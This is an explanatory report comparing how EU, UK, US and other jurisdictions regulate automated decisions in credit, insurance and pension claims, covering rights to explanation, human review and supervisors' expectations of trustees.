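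In the second case, a phone company in Austria refused to sign or renew a €10-a-month mobile phone contract with a customer, CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she could not be relied on to pay. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

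The company had told CK that certain social and demographic data had been "given equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how the score had been produced. CK then asked Vienna's city council to enforce the ruling, but the council refused because it considered that the company had done enough, even though the company had told her nothing new since the ruling.

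CK challenged the council's refusal in the Vienna administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought that the company should disclose the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought that the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The court had good reason to want a check, because the company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment sent to the phone company was that she could not afford €10 a month.

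In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that the right of access includes a genuine right to an explanation. The explanation is mainly meant to help people use their rights under Article 22, because they cannot properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the system used and how. This duty applies even when the system is complex.

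An explanation must be concise and intelligible, so sending someone the formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The expert's list alone would therefore not have been sufficient. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. For example, a letter to someone refused an ill-health pension could explain that the software had relied on her age, diagnosis and 74 days of sick leave. If the letter also said that the software would have accepted her claim had a specialist described her condition as permanent, she would know what evidence to get.

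CK still had to find out whether the company was telling the truth. The CJEU said that she could obtain the real credit profile through the right of access, and that the company had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. This works if the person already suspects that something is wrong, but someone who receives a plausible false explanation has no obvious way to discover that it is false.

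The CJEU ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a statute that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A pension software vendor therefore can't avoid this review by calling its model confidential.

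Both cases took years. OQ complained to the commissioner in October 2018, and the CJEU gave its judgment in December 2023. CK won in Austria in October 2019 but waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling, and her case then went back to Vienna. Later claimants can rely on both rulings without going through the same process, but a member with a terminal illness would need the data protection authority to act within weeks.

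### The proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part that amends the AI Act is already law, but the part that amends the GDPR is not. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, argued that it would turn Article 22 of the GDPR from a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. The plan would also make it easier to show that an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract.

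The member states have resisted the first of these changes. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early version of their compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) of 21 May, again describes a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it keeps the looser test of necessity. An organisation could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision, although it would have to choose the less intrusive of two equally effective automated methods. An insurer could therefore more easily justify using software alone to decide withdrawals from personal pensions. The draft's recital on Article 22 does not mention health data.

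The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced it the same day. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* covers what the position says on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but not Article 22, so the May draft remains the better guide to what the governments want. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reported was due in February. For now, Article 22 applies as the CJEU has interpreted it.

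### The AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions mostly stop applying once a person takes a meaningful part in the decision. The EU's 2024 AI Act also covers software that helps people decide. Its main duties apply only to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists which uses count as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep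 any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people that it is using the system to make, or help make, decisions about them. Neither article generally requires a person to approve each decision, so a human on the loop could be enough.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation. It applies if an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The decision does not have to be solely automated. The right does not apply where other EU law already provides it.

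The financial uses divide as follows. The entries marked "probably" are readings of the Act's text, not rulings.

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Judging an individual's creditworthiness | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the entry on credit excludes it |
| Assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing an annuity by the buyer's health | Probably, as EU insurance law treats annuities as life insurance |
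| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Recommending investments | No |
| Deciding on a state pension or disability benefit | Probably |
| Deciding on an occupational pension | Probably not |

State pensions come under the EU AI Act's high-risk entry on public authorities that use AI to decide who is eligible for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The entry doesn't mention pensions, but the Act's preamble refers to social security benefits and to protection in illness and old age. Much of the software that calculates state pensions will still fall outside the Act, because the preamble excludes programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, such as a calculator that applies the statutory formula. A machine-learning model that predicts whether someone will be able to work again is an AI system, and it could be high-risk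 if a benefit agency used it to decide disability pensions.

Occupational pensions have no entry of their own. A private pension fund is not a public authority and does not normally act for one. A lawyer might argue that the entry on employment applies, because it covers AI used for decisions about the terms of a working relationship or its termination. That argument has some force if the employer decides the claim and ending the job is part of the decision, but it is much weaker if independent trustees decide or if the member left the employer years ago. So two people with the same illness could have different rights, depending on whether a benefit agency or a company pension fund turned them down.

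These duties were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes a draft with the same dates and attributes the delay to late standards and guidance. The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), presented the changes as helping companies while keeping the law's main provisions. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the duties on oversight, but it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to be much use to people before December 2027.

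### Britain's change of approach

In Britain, section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since 5 February 2026. Article 22 prohibited solely automated decisions with significant effects, with some exceptions, while the new articles generally allow them if the organisation has safeguards in place.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. If a score largely settles the outcome, the reviewer's involvement is less likely to count as meaningful. As in the EU, the effects don't have to be bad for the rules to apply, although the Act's separate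 rules for the police cover only adverse decisions.

Article 22C sets out four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about solely automated decisions it has taken about them, and must enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. The EU's minimum list contains the last three. British law adds the duty to give information but does not use the word "explanation", and it is unclear how detailed the information has to be. A letter stating that software refused a claim would give the member some information, but it wouldn't help her contest the refusal, which the organisation must also enable her to do.

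A lender can now let a model accept and refuse applicants on the basis of its legitimate interest in quick, consistent decisions, as long as the applicants' own interests do not override it. It doesn't have to show that automation is necessary for the contract. Organisations cannot base these decisions on the new list of "recognised" legitimate interests, which they can otherwise rely on without weighing them against the individual's interests. Preventing crime is on that list, so a pension scheme that lets software block suspicious transfers by itself will need another basis, such as a legal duty or an ordinary legitimate interest that it has weighed against the member's interests.

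The stricter rule for sensitive data, in Article 22B, is close to the old law. An organisation cannot solely automate a significant decision based even partly on health data unless it meets one of two conditions. The first is that the person has explicitly consented to the use of all the personal data on which the decision is based. The second is that the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and that using the data is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

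An ill-health claim nearly always involves medical evidence, so schemes will have to meet one of these conditions or have a person decide. Consent has to cover everything the software uses. If the member agrees to the use of her doctor's report but the software also uses her employer's attendance records, the scheme doesn't meet the first condition. The second is difficult for a private scheme to meet. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 lists the purposes that can count as substantial public interest. One of these purposes concerns occupational pensions, but it covers only health data about a member's parents, grandparents and siblings, and it excludes decisions about those relatives. A scheme set up by statute, such as the NHS scheme, might be able to rely on a broader purpose for functions that legislation gives it.

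This rule also applies to approvals. A scheme might want software to accept obvious claims at once and send the rest to a person, which would be kinder to people who are very ill. But it may need the member's consent to accept a claim automatically. The scheme can ask for consent on the claim form and offer a human decision to anyone who refuses. Most people with a strong claim would presumably agree.

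Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful, specify which decisions have significant effects, and add to the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve these regulations. A broad definition of meaningful involvement would exempt many decisions from the safeguards without changing the safeguards themselves.

The ICO's draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026), interprets the new articles and includes criteria for meaningful human involvement. It was still under consultation in June. It will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO has yet to develop.

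### One refused pension under both laws

Suppose a 54-year-old care worker with multiple sclerosis has built up a defined benefit pension of £12,000 a year. She can normally draw it from 65, or immediately if she is permanently unable to do her job. Software reads her claim form, her doctor's report and her attendance record, and estimates a 38% chance that she will never return to work. The threshold is 50%, so the software refuses her claim. The refusal costs her up to £132,000 in pension payments before she reaches 65.

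If the software also sends the letter and nobody looks at the claim, British and EU law give nearly the same result. Both treat this as a solely automated decision based partly on health data, and forbid it unless she has explicitly consented or the scheme can rely on a substantial public interest recognised in law. In the EU, which interests are recognised depends partly on the country. Britain's move from prohibiting solely automated decisions in general to permitting them therefore makes little difference to her. If she did consent, either law lets her ask for a person to reconsider the claim.

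She would have a stronger right to an explanation in the EU. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* entitles her to an intelligible account of how the software used her data, and the scheme cannot refuse simply because the vendor regards its model as secret. In Britain she has the right to information in Article 22C and a right of access. British courts may consider that CJEU judgment but don't have to follow it, because it came after Britain left the EU. She can also complain to the Pensions Ombudsman, who expects schemes to show how the evidence supports their conclusion, so she may still get a similar explanation in Britain.

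Now suppose an outside company produces the 38% and the trustees follow its scores in nearly every case. In the EU, she has a good argument under SCHUFA that the company itself made an automated decision. In Britain, she would have to argue that the trustees' involvement was not meaningful, using the extent of the profiling as evidence. That argument could well succeed, but her rights would be against whoever was responsible for the decision, most likely the trustees, who may know little about the model.

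Under both European and British law, if an administrator reads the medical evidence, consults a doctor and agrees with the software, the decision is no longer solely automated, and the claimant probably loses the special right to an explanation of the software's logic. She can still get a copy of her data, which should include the 38%. From December 2027, Article 86 would help an EU claimant in this position if a benefit agency had refused her a state disability pension, but it probably would not help a member of an occupational scheme.

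The two laws differ most when health data plays no part. Suppose the scheme requires five years' service before it will consider an ill-health claim, and the software rejects a different member because the records show only four years and ten months. In Britain the scheme can automate that refusal on any suitable legal basis, provided it has the four safeguards. In the EU the refusal would first have to fall under one of Article 22's exceptions, and a trust-based scheme might need the member's consent for that. In both places the member can have a person check the dates. If the payroll department recorded his first day as 1 July when he started on 1 March, that check would help him more than an explanation of the software's logic.

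## What do the United States and other countries require?

The United States has no general federal law on automated decisions. Congress has instead regulated one kind of decision at a time. Lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a loan officer or a computer made them, but federal credit law does not entitle a refused applicant to have a person look at the application again. Members of private workplace pension plans who are refused benefits are entitled to written reasons and a review. A few states are adding human review for other decisions, but they exempt much of finance.

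### Reasons for a refused loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending and requires lenders to state their reasons for adverse decisions, which makes discriminatory reasons harder to hide. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) wrote to implement the Act, requires lenders to send an adverse action notice whenever they turn an applicant down. They must also send one to existing customers when closing an account or worsening its terms, unless the change affects substantially all accounts of that class, as the law firm Venable (2023) explains.

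The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives lenders 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must be in writing, but it doesn't have to contain the reasons. It can instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them, so those who don't ask may never learn why they were refused. The lender must answer a request within 30 days. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can do all of this orally.

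The lender must give specific reasons, including the main ones. It is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the minimum score or to cite internal policy. According to the CFPB's official comments, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, even if they seem odd. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against him, the notice must include it.

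But a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Suppose a model lowers a woman's score because she moved house eight months ago. The notice can give the reason as "length of residence" without telling her that eight months was too short or that two years would have been enough. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the European Union's top court required considerably more explanation.

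The comments also cover lenders that use both a model and a person. If the lender refuses an application because of the score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the score. If the application passes scoring and an underwriter then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If a borderline score sends the application to an underwriter who refuses it, the reasons must come from both. The lender therefore has to record which stage produced the refusal. Regulation B allows several methods of identifying the main factors in a score.

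The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a separate notice when a company relies on a credit report. This applies to other companies as well as lenders, and Consumer Finance Monitor's *ECOA and FCRA Adverse Action Notice Overview* (2025) gives the example of an insurer that denies or cancels coverage. A lender that used a credit score must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it (five if recent credit inquiries are one of them). Those factors explain the score, not the refusal, so the lender must still give the reasons Regulation B requires. The Act also lets people dispute errors in their credit report, but a correction doesn't oblige the lender to reconsider.

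### Do the CFPB's circulars on algorithms still stand?

The CFPB issued a circular on complex algorithms in 2022 and another in 2023, but its *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

The 2022 circular advised that lenders must give the same specific reasons even when they use a "black-box" model they may not understand. Its withdrawal changes little, because the duty comes from Regulation B, which has no exception for complicated models. The CFPB has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) describes three changes, none of which concerns the notices. The current official comments, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still require lenders to give the factors actually scored as reasons.

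Losing the 2023 circular probably matters more. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that ticking a box satisfies the law only if the reason is specific and was a principal one. It dealt with lenders that use unusual data, such as where someone shops. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit on that basis could not just write "purchasing history" and would have to give details such as the type of shop. Without the circular, a lender can argue that "purchasing history" is as specific as "length of residence", which the comments expressly allow, and a court could accept or reject that argument.

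The July amendments also make the notices less useful for challenging discrimination. Regulation B used to recognise the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be discriminatory if it harmed one group more than others, even unintentionally. The CFPB has removed that test, so a borrower who learns that a model penalised her postcode now has less basis for a challenge under federal rules. Some states still accept claims based on unintended effects. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* cites a 2025 Massachusetts settlement with a student lender, partly over AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants.

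None of this helps someone whose pension claim fails, because claiming a pension is not applying for credit.

### What a private pension plan owes its members

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension and benefit plans. It does not cover plans for government employees or most church plans. Social Security, the state pension, has its own appeals process, which includes a hearing before a judge. Section 503 of ERISA, quoted in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (2000), requires a plan that denies a claim to give "the specific reasons for such denial" in writing and in language the member can understand. The plan must also offer "a full and fair review by the appropriate named fiduciary". A fiduciary, like a British trustee, has a legal duty to act in members' interests, and a named fiduciary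 is one identified through the plan's documents.

The Labor Department's claims regulation fills in the procedure. It covers retirement plans as well as health and disability plans, though U.S. Department of Labor's *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation* notes that the standards differ. The law firm Vorys (2018) lists what a denial notice must contain:

- the reasons for the denial
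- the specific plan provisions behind it
- any further information the member could supply, and why the plan needs it
- how to appeal, and the right to sue if the appeal fails

An ERISA denial notice must cite the plan provisions behind the decision, and this is the most useful addition to what a refused borrower gets. Suppose a plan pays a pension only to people with five years of service, and counts a year only if the employee worked at least 1,000 hours. Software credits a warehouse worker with four years and rejects her claim. A notice like those under Regulation B could give the reason as "length of service". An ERISA notice must cite the five-year rule and the 1,000-hour rule, so she knows to ask about her hours. The plan must also give her the relevant records free of charge if she asks. If they show 980 hours in 2019 and her payslips show 1,040, she has grounds for an appeal.

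"Relevant" records include anything the plan generated while deciding the claim, even if the plan did not rely on it. Risk scores and a model's draft recommendations seem to qualify. American pension members may therefore be able to see the software's output even without a law on automated decisions, although the output alone does not show how the model arrived at it.

Plans normally have 90 days to decide an ordinary pension claim. The member then has at least 60 days to appeal, and the plan normally has another 60 to respond. The reviewer must consider everything the member submits, including new evidence. But the regulation does not require a different reviewer for an ordinary pension claim, so the committee that rejected the warehouse worker could also hear her appeal. If a union contract has its own grievance and arbitration procedure, that procedure can replace the plan's review, according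 to the regulation's text on eCFR.

### Stricter rules for disability claims

A member who claims a pension because of disability has stronger rights. The plan must normally decide within 45 days, and the member then has 180 days to appeal. The reviewer cannot be the person who made the first decision or someone who works under that person, and must not defer to that decision. If the first decision depended on a medical judgement, the reviewer must consult a suitable health professional who had no part in it.

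Bolton's *DOL Issues Final Regulations on Disability Claims* (2016) explains that a plan must also discuss why it disagrees with the health and vocational professionals whose views it rejects, or with a finding by the Social Security Administration that the claimant is disabled. Boilerplate about different definitions of disability is not enough. A model that outputs "38% likely to be permanently disabled" cannot meet this requirement, because the number doesn't explain why the plan disagrees with the doctor's letter. A person or other software would have to write that explanation, and the plan would have to take responsibility for it.

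Plans must also keep their decision-makers impartial, including outside medical experts. According to United Policyholders' *Reforming Disability Claim Procedures Under ERISA*, a plan cannot avoid this duty by hiring a company that then hires the expert. A plan may not choose a doctor because she tends to refuse claims. It is less clear that this rule stops a plan from choosing software for the same reason, because the regulation was written for human decision-makers, but the general duty to act in members' interests ought to prevent it.

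These protections depend on who decides whether the member is disabled. Under the Labor Department's 2016 rule, published on GovInfo, a claim for disability benefits doesn't count as a disability claim if the pension plan simply accepts someone else's finding, for example by paying anyone whom Social Security considers disabled. The plan then only has to check for the award, and the ordinary pension rules apply.

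### When software makes the first decision

Section 503 does not prevent software from making the first decision on a claim. The claims regulation has no separate rule for automated denials, and the Labor Department does not appear to have issued guidance on them. The denial notice must give the same kind of reasons whether a person or software rejected the claim, so a plan that can't extract those reasons from its model shouldn't use it to reject claims.

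The appeal is harder to automate because a fiduciary must review it, and ERISA gives that role to a "person", which excludes software. But a company can be a fiduciary, and the statute doesn't explicitly require a human employee to read the file. A fiduciary that ran the appeal through the same model and confirmed the result would struggle to call this a full and fair review, although no court appears to have decided the point for a pension.

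The closest case concerns PxDx, a system used by the health insurer Cigna to compare a patient's procedure with the diagnosis. NFP (2025), a benefits consultancy, cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica that the system denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, with Cigna's doctors spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Members of employer health plans sued, arguing that their plans required a medical director to review whether treatment was necessary, and that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty by letting PxDx do it.

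The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) allowed part of the case to go ahead. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* reports that the claims for unpaid benefits failed because the members had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. The order also dismissed a separate ERISA claim for three of the six plaintiffs but allowed the other three to pursue it. Cigna (2025) denies violating ERISA and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The ruling does not settle who is right because, as Courthouse News points out, a judge at this stage considers only whether the claim is plausible.

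A pension member could make the same argument if her plan's documents give the decision to a committee and the committee never sees her claim. This protection is weak because it depends on the plan's wording, which an employer could amend to let software decide.

### Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. A federal court blocked enforcement of the old law in April 2026 (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and the governor signed the new law on 14 May. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

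The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers software that "materially influences" a decision about lending or other financial services, insurance, public benefits, jobs, housing, education or health care. Having an employee approve the result doesn't exempt a company, because the software's output only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome. The bill's scope is wider than that of European and British data protection law, whose special rights mostly stop applying once a person is meaningfully involved.

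If the decision goes against someone, the company must describe the decision and the software's role in it within 30 days. The person can then ask for the name of the system and the kinds and sources of data it used. The Act does not explicitly require the company to give the main reasons for the outcome, so a Colorado notice could be less informative than an ordinary credit refusal notice. The state's attorney general has to adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and these could require more information.

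The person can also correct wrong data and request a human review. The Act defines the review well. The reviewer must have training, authority to overturn the decision and enough information to understand the output, and must consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output". But companies must provide a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the Act does not explain when a review is too expensive, so a lender might claim that reviewing a decision about a $500 loan is.

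The exemptions remove much of finance:

- Insurers subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business.
- Fraud prevention is outside the Act, so a bank that freezes a withdrawal owes no review under it.
- Lenders can rely on their federal notice if it also contains what Colorado requires. This exemption covers only the notice, so a refused borrower still gains a right to human review that federal law lacks.

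Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, so individuals cannot sue under it. Companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need two-fifths of one full-time employee. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the Act for not allowing private lawsuits and for exempting too many industries.

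The Act does not mention pensions. A provider of individual retirement accounts might be offering a "financial service", which the Act does not define. For most private workplace plans, the term's meaning hardly matters because ERISA overrides state laws that relate to the plans it covers. A state that tried to impose its own procedure for claims under these plans would probably lose in court.

### California

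California's rules came into force in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That part applies only where software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) count a person as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. A business is therefore still covered if its staff simply approve the output.

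Businesses must let people opt out of automated decisions about loans, bank accounts, jobs, housing, education and health care. They need not offer the opt-out if they let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Most lenders would presumably choose the appeal, since they would have to review a decision only when somebody appeals.

On request, a business must also explain in plain language how the software processed that person's data and how it used the output. This requirement is closer to the European right than anything in Regulation B. But unlike EU law, the rules let a business leave out trade secrets without first showing them to a regulator or court.

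Lending is central to these rules as written, but California's privacy law exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, as a comparison in the National Law Review shows. This exemption covers most of what a bank knows about its personal customers, so the rules may not apply to the data in a typical loan application. Data that insurers collect for insurance transactions is also exempt. In *California's new automated decisionmaking technology rules*, Capco still expects the rules to affect many financial institutions.

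The definition of financial services includes credit, payments and deposit accounts, but not pensions, investments or insurance. A lawyer could argue that the entry on employment covers pensions, because it includes pay "or another benefit" and the regulations elsewhere define employment benefits to include retirement programmes. That argument would face an objection under ERISA for private plans, and government employers are not "businesses" under the regulations.

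### Australia, Quebec and Singapore

Australia imposes the lightest duty. From 10 December 2026, amendments to its Privacy Act require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions computer programs make, or substantially help to make, and what kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty covers any computer program, so a superannuation fund (the Australian form of workplace pension) can't leave out software merely because it applies fixed rules. But a member whose disability claim is refused will learn only that the fund uses software for such claims. The amendments don't entitle her to reasons for the refusal or to have a person review it.

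Quebec gives individuals much more. Section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy law, in force since September 2023, applies when an enterprise bases a decision exclusively on automated processing of personal information. The enterprise must tell the person that it did so by the time it announces the decision. If asked, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors that led to the decision. The person can also present observations to an employee who is in a position to review the decision, but the section does not require the employee to change it or to reply. The section covers all such decisions, including minor ones and approvals. A private pension plan probably counts as an enterprise, because Quebec law defines the term to include administering property. A similar section binds public bodies, such as the agency that runs the Quebec Pension Plan.

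Singapore's financial supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, relies on principles it published in 2018. Under these principles, financial firms should explain on request what data they used in an AI-driven decision about a customer and how the data affected it. They should also let customers appeal, and consider verified new information when they review the decision. This would help someone with a wrong date in their record, but the principles are voluntary and don't require a person to do the review. They cover insurers that sell annuities, but not the Central Provident Fund, the compulsory savings scheme on which most Singaporeans depend in retirement, because a government board runs it.

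| Rule | Who must give reasons? | Who must offer a human? | Are pensions covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Lenders, though sometimes only on request | Nobody | No |
| ERISA | Plans that deny a claim | Plans, through a fiduciary's review on appeal | Yes, most private workplace plans |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Companies must describe the decision and the software's role | The same companies, where commercially reasonable | Not named; ERISA probably excludes private workplace plans |
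| California, from January 2027 | Businesses, on request | Businesses that don't offer an opt-out | Not named; probably very few |
| Australia, from 10 December 2026 | Nobody; organisations publish a general description | Nobody | Yes, superannuation funds |
| Quebec | Enterprises and public bodies, on request | The same bodies, to hear observations | Probably |
| Singapore (voluntary) | Financial firms, on request | Nobody explicitly; firms should offer a review | Insurers' annuities, but not the Central Provident Fund |

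## What do financial and pension supervisors expect of firms and trustees?

A member of an American pension plan whose claim fails can demand written reasons and a review, but this individual right has no effect until she uses it. Financial supervisors rely more on governance duties, which oblige a firm or a board of trustees to run its systems properly whether or not anyone complains. The member usually can't enforce these duties herself. The supervisor enforces them by asking for evidence that the controls work and ordering changes if they don't.

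Suppose a benefit calculator applies the wrong inflation increase and underpays 4,000 pensioners by £6 a month. Each loses £72 a year, and most will never check the figure, but together they lose £288,000 a year. Trustees who have to test the calculator before using it can catch the error for everyone, while a right to complain helps only the few who notice. Supervisors also have far too few staff to rehear individual claims, but they can examine how a firm tests its models. But a scheme with excellent controls can still get one person's claim wrong, and a governance duty does not give that person a right to be heard.

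### What the Pensions Regulator asks of trustees

Britain has no single AI regulator. Each supervisor applies shared principles in its own field (Mayer Brown, 2026), so trustees need to consider both the ICO's guidance on personal data and the Pensions Regulator's guidance on running the scheme.

The Pensions Regulator set out its first expectations on AI in its *AI plan* (2026), published on 20 May. Trustees "remain accountable for decisions and outcomes" when they delegate work to an administrator, and they need to know where and how anyone is using AI on the scheme's behalf. The regulator expects them to test AI systems before use and regularly afterwards, and to check that administrators and advisers have similarly robust controls. They must also comply with data protection law on automated decisions. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard warns in *Pensions Regulator AI plan* (2026) that trustees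 may not know everywhere their providers use AI, and that existing contracts may barely mention it.

The regulator separates its expectations from its recommendations, and it only recommends being open with members about AI "where appropriate". But data protection law requires the scheme to inform a member about a solely automated decision with significant effects, which a trustee who read only the plan might not realise.

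Fuller guidance followed on 29 October. The pensions blogger Tapper (2026) reproduced its seven principles in *The Pensions Regulator takes on artificial intelligence with its own*. Trustees stay accountable when they outsource, and AI should support their judgement, not replace it. Oversight and human involvement should be proportionate to the risk. Trustees should consider what members need to understand, and should be able to explain decisions that AI has informed. The other principles cover using AI only for real problems, keeping the scheme running if the AI fails, data quality, and fair treatment of members who are vulnerable or not online.

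Proportionality leaves trustees a lot of discretion. Occasional checks are enough for AI-drafted newsletters, where a mistake does little harm, but a person should review a transfer before it is released, because an error may cost a member all her savings. Trustees have to decide for themselves how to treat the uses in between, such as software that sorts members' letters by urgency.

The principle on explanation applies more widely than the special rights in British data protection law, which do not apply when a person is meaningfully involved in the decision. The regulator still expects trustees to be able to explain such a decision if AI informed it. Trustees can largely decide how much of that explanation to give the member.

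A working group convened by The Pensions Regulator launched a practical guide for trustees on 24 November, according to Professional Pensions' *TPR-convened working group sets out practical guide to AI for trustees* (2026).

### What legal force does this have?

The October guidance applies existing duties to AI and adds no separate requirements, as Tapper notes. The most important duty comes from the Pensions Act 2004, which requires most workplace schemes to have an effective system of governance, including internal controls. The regulator's code of practice explains what that involves. Courts and tribunals must take the code into account where it is relevant, but they don't have to do so with guidance.

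The regulator therefore can't penalise trustees merely for ignoring the AI guidance. But if nobody tested a model and it underpaid members for three years, the regulator could treat the lack of testing as a failure of internal controls and issue a binding improvement notice. The members could also complain to the Pensions Ombudsman, who might regard the guidance as evidence of what a careful scheme would have done.

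Trustees are accountable, but they do not personally pay for every mistake. Scheme rules often protect trustees who acted honestly, and the scheme may be able to recover its losses from the administrator under their contract.

It will be hard to tell whether the guidance works. The regulator plans to report every year on matters such as engagement with its guidance and how many discussions about AI its innovation service has held. Those figures could show that trustees are paying attention, but not that members are getting the right pension. The regulator intends to develop measures of safe adoption in later years.

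### The pensions industry on nominal oversight

On 29 July 2026, the Society of Pension Professionals published *Governance in the Age of AI*, a framework with no official status. Its five principles are transparency, accountability, proportionality to risk, security by design and meaningful human oversight, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *SPP paper on "Governance in the Age of AI"* (2026).

The Society's most useful warning is that a scheme cannot escape the rules on automated decisions through nominal oversight, where a person formally approves a decision without really assessing it. For its article *SPP AI Governance Framework*, the finance magazine CFI.co asked the Society whether administrators and advisers currently meet the ICO's draft criteria for meaningful human involvement. Jo Fellowes, who chairs the Society's administration committee, replied that these firms had not been challenged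 enough for the answer to be known. This is a striking admission, since the Society represents many of them.

The Society also thinks automated decision-making is unlikely to be appropriate for ill-health cases. British law allows it with the member's explicit consent, so the Society is recommending a stricter standard than the law requires.

Many contracts with administrators predate the spread of AI. The Society suggests that trustees ask for terms requiring providers to disclose their use of AI, give notice when they extend it and supply evidence of their quality checks. Trustees should also decide how serious an AI incident must be before the administrator has to report it to them directly. These terms are sensible, but a small scheme may struggle to get a large administrator to accept them. Part of the legal advice seems out of date. Under the framework, as Addleshaw Goddard summarise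 it, trustees should assess AI that influences benefits against Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which Articles 22A to 22D had replaced in February.

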